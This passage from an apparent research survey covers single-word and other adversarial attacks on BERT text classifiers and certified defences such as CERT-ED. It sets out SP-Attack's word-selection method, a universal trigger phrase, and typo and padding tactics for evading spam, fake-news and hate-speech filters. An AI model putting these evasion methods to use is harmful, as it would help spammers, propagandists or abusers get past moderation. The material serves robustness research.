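Averages don't show how many attacks change far fewer words. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted the successful attacks on BERT that changed exactly one word, then built SP-Attack, which changes at most one word. *Expert Systems* published the study in July 2025, but the classifiers it tests are still BERT and its close relatives.

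| Attack | AG News: success | AG News: successes with one word | MR: success | MR: successes with one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| Clare | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

The success rate here is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack found a version that BERT mislabels and that an automatic measure rates as similar to the original.

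SP-Attack estimates how many texts would change label if each word in BERT's vocabulary replaced one of their words. It keeps the 50 words with the highest estimates and tries each at every position in the text it is attacking. From the versions that change the label, it selects the one that scores best on similarity and fluency. The preparation requires access to the model's internals, so Xu and colleagues suggest that the attacker is likely to be an insider, who could leak the list of words to others.

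TextFooler found a one-word change for about 11% of the news items (17.0% of 65.2%), while SP-Attack found one for 82.7%. The number of words an attack changes is therefore a poor guide to the minimum needed to fool the classifier. TextFooler tries replacing words in order of importance, considers only near-synonyms and keeps each change, so it may alter nine words when one well-chosen replacement would have been enough.

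Xu and colleagues also tried every vocabulary word at every position, without requiring that the text keep its meaning. This took 197 hours of GPU time for AG News and 115 for MR. An average word could change the label of about 9% of the news items and 16% of the review sentences. The most powerful 0.1% of words could change as many as 38.7% and 49.4%.

A certified radius of one for arbitrary replacements rules out all of these single-word changes for the text it covers, including those that SP-Attack missed. The median radius on AG News is three or four, so at least half of the test items have that protection. SAFER's certificate would help only if the new word were a listed synonym of the word it replaced.

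Training alone gives weaker protection. Xu and colleagues retrained BERT on texts with single-word changes, which reduced SP-Attack's success rate from 82.7% to 33.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 61.8% on MR. Changing one word could still fool the retrained classifier on about a third of the AG News items it had classified correctly.

### Correct labels beyond the radius

TextFooler has no fixed budget. It goes on replacing words until the label changes or it has tried them all, so it can leave the certified region of any text. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues ran it directly against smoothed classifiers that delete or mask 90% of the words. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

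| Collection | Undefended | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 22.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| IMDB | 8.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Spam-assassin | 36.2% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 64.6% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 50.7% | 80.7% | 83.5% |

No text can have a certified radius above six words at this setting, yet many texts kept their label under an attack that typically changes nine or more words when used on an ordinary model.

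The proof explains part of this, because it assumes that the base classifier gets every copy containing an edited word wrong. Suppose 95% of a news item's random copies are classified as "sport" and an attacker replaces nine words. At a deletion rate of 90%, about 39% of the copies contain none of the nine. If 95% of those are still classified as "sport", they contribute about 37 percentage points. "Sport" then needs another 13 points to keep its majority, which it gets if the base classifier is right about little more than a fifth of the remaining copies. That should be easy, since a copy with one altered word may also contain "coach" or "league". The proof can't assume it, though, because the scores don't rule out a classifier that gets all of those copies wrong.

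Most word changes are harmless even to an undefended classifier, but a certificate has to allow for the few that aren't. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on AG News items, replacing the same share of words either at random positions or where the words mattered most. BERT's accuracy was 80.8% with random positions and 12.5% when the attack chose the most important words.

Accuracy under one attack says little about the next attack, as the undefended spam filter in *CERT-ED* illustrates:

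| Attack on the undefended spam filter | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| BAE, insertions only | 94.8% |
| Clare | 92.1% |
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 80.2% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 54.6% |
| TextFooler | 36.2% |

Tests with only Clare and BAE would have made this filter look nearly immune. The 95.5% that CERT-ED kept under TextFooler could look equally misleading once someone designs an attack against random deletion. Each attack was also limited to ten minutes, so an attacker with more time might do better. The certified radius of six for the median spam email does not depend on the attack.

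### When the label ought to change

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep the same label after an edit reverses the meaning, as in the review that ends "truly dreadful". Researchers call this excessive invariance.

Texts with opposite meanings also limit each other's radii. Two replaced words turn the twelve-word review into "The film was good at first but the ending was truly dreadful." A third text, "The film was slow at first but the ending was truly dreadful", is one replacement away from each review. If the classifier labeled both reviews correctly and each had a radius of one, it would have to label the third text both positive and negative. So at least one of the reviews has a radius of zero, or the classifier mislabels one of them. In general, if d replacements turn a text into one with a different true label and the classifier labels both correctly, their radii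 add up to at most d − 1.

Certified accuracy doesn't reflect this conflict because the test set contains the original review with its correct label but normally not the reversed version. The classifier therefore gets credit for a large radius without being penalized for the resulting error on the reversed version.

The conflict matters most for short reviews, where one word often determines the sentiment, and least for news topics, because four new words rarely turn a football report into a business story.

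Some attacks have the same problem. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that a language model filling the gap in "the food was ___" may well replace "good" with "bad", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning. Their attack, BAE, therefore discards candidates that score too low on an automatic measure of similarity. If such a filter misses a change in meaning, the attack is recorded as a success even though the classifier was right to change its label.

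### What readers make of the altered texts

Several groups have asked people to label texts that TextFooler had altered. The results for this one attack range widely:

| Measured by | Texts | Original label kept by readers: unaltered texts | Original label kept by readers: TextFooler's versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | MR | – | 92% |
| Xu and colleagues | MR | – | 69% |
| Xu and colleagues | AG News | – | 80% |
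| Garg and Ramakrishnan | Three sentiment collections | 90% to 96% | 79% to 83% |
| Li and colleagues (Clare) | AG News | 71% | 70% |

Results for attacked texts need to be compared with results for the unaltered ones. In the Clare paper, readers agreed with the official topic of only 71% of the original news items, because categories such as business and technology overlap. Agreement was just one point lower after the attack, so it hardly affected how people understood the topic. On sentiment, Garg and Ramakrishnan found a larger drop, of 7 to 17 points.

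The gap between 92% and 69% on MR is harder to explain. Jin and colleagues attacked an older network instead of BERT, and they compared the labels people gave the original and altered sentences, whereas Xu and colleagues asked people whether the altered sentence kept its label. Xu and colleagues' readers approved a larger share of SP-Attack's sentences, 93% on MR and 87% on AG News, which suggests that changing one word tends to harm the meaning less than changing several.

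TextFooler seems to do worse where the exact wording matters, such as in deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people gave the correct answer for only 71.5% of the question pairs TextFooler had altered. One of TextFooler's replacements changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

Morris and colleagues, whose stricter similarity thresholds removed most of two attacks' successes, also object to how researchers ask people to judge similarity. People who are asked whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes just because most of the words match, even if the meaning is different. Morris and colleagues propose asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The wording matters just as much in *Text-CRS*, where Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge similarity.

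TextFooler was rated better in *Elephant in the Room* (2020), where it was the only one of the tested attacks whose altered texts were acceptable paraphrases of a set of Yelp reviews. This ranks it above the other attacks but doesn't show whether its changes are good enough.

People also find it difficult to change a classifier's label without changing the text's sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), online crowdworkers changed words by hand until a classifier switched its label. Other readers judged that only 58% of these texts had kept their sentiment.

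If these judgements are right and about a third of TextFooler's successes on MR changed the sentiment, an ordinary classifier is less fragile than its accuracy under attack implies. A smoothed classifier that keeps the old label for those texts is counted as robust, even though the label may be wrong.

### Rewrites, long additions and scattered typos

Many edits that preserve a text's meaning exceed a radius of ten words. The paraphrase "It starts slowly yet it finishes beautifully" is twelve edits away from the twelve-word review, and a language model can similarly rewrite a whole email. Huang and colleagues describe attacks that paraphrase entire sentences, typically with language models, but do not test any in *CERT-ED*. Zhang and colleagues also leave them out of Text-CRS, arguing that paraphrasing and irrelevant sentences make it hard to preserve the original meaning. This objection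 is weaker now that language models are good at rewriting.

Added text can leave the meaning unchanged. Appending "I saw it with my sister on a rainy Sunday afternoon" to a film review would not change its verdict, but it takes eleven insertions, nearly twice the largest radius possible at a deletion rate of 90%. *AdvExpander* tested an attack that lengthens texts instead of replacing words, and people labelled the lengthened IMDB reviews and question pairs about as accurately as the originals.

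Some additions are short enough for a certificate to cover. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives an example in which adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of a positive film review makes a classifier label it negative. The same trigger works on many texts, so an attacker only has to find it once. A certified radius of three edits would rule out this attack, but the median IMDB review reaches that radius only at a deletion rate of 95%. Any reader would notice the nonsense words, but nobody checks the text when filtering is fully automatic.

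Ten misspelt words would also exceed the radius of almost every IMDB review, yet people would read the text without difficulty. DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that matter most to the classifier, reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy on IMDB to 30.0%. Accuracy was 45.9% with RanMASK and 49.9% with CERT-ED, both lower than under TextFooler.

Zhang and colleagues note that a spelling checker can repair many typos, as does the Clare paper. The certificate still holds after this repair if the checker corrects each word without looking at the others. A checker that uses the whole sentence could turn one edit into several, as CluCERT's filter can.

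### What a spammer can afford

Huang and colleagues added spam and unreliable news datasets to their tests because attackers have a reason to fool classifiers on such text, whereas they have little to gain from getting a football report classified as business. This followed advice that Yangyi Chen and colleagues gave in 2022. The added datasets also have some of the largest certified radii.

But real attackers also have more freedom to edit than laboratory attacks allow, since those are designed to keep the original text almost intact. A spammer only needs the recipient to see the offer and the link, so they can change everything else in a 228-word email and add fifty harmless words at the bottom. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may choose to make many edits.

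Padding is the exception, because a certificate that starts from the received email covers far more added words than replaced ones. When 95% of the copies were labelled "not spam" at a deletion rate of 90%, it covered 21 added words. If all 4,000 copies agree, it covers about 60. The guarantee no longer holds if the sender has also rewritten the offer.

On fake news, BERT-ATTACK changed about ten words of an 885-word article, near the upper end of the certified radii, while TextFooler changed about 104. A deletion certificate for 104 replaced words would need a deletion rate above 99.3%, so the base classifier would have to recognize fake news from about six words at a time and almost always be right.

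Neither average separates attacks that pass off fake articles as real, which are the ones that matter to a propagandist, from attacks that make real articles look fake. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make a classifier call a real article fake, but that the reverse was much harder. A publisher of false stories might therefore need more edits than the averages suggest. But that publisher also writes the article, and can have a language model produce new versions until one gets through, however many words differ.

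Short posts give an attacker few words to change, but changing one may be enough. Xu and colleagues tested SP-Attack on a hate speech collection averaging 23 words per text. Replacing one word fooled BERT on 92.1% of the texts it had classified correctly, and still on 64.4% after the special training. A certified radius of one or two words would substantially improve a hate speech moderation system, if the classifier could reach it without ignoring the one word that makes a post hateful.
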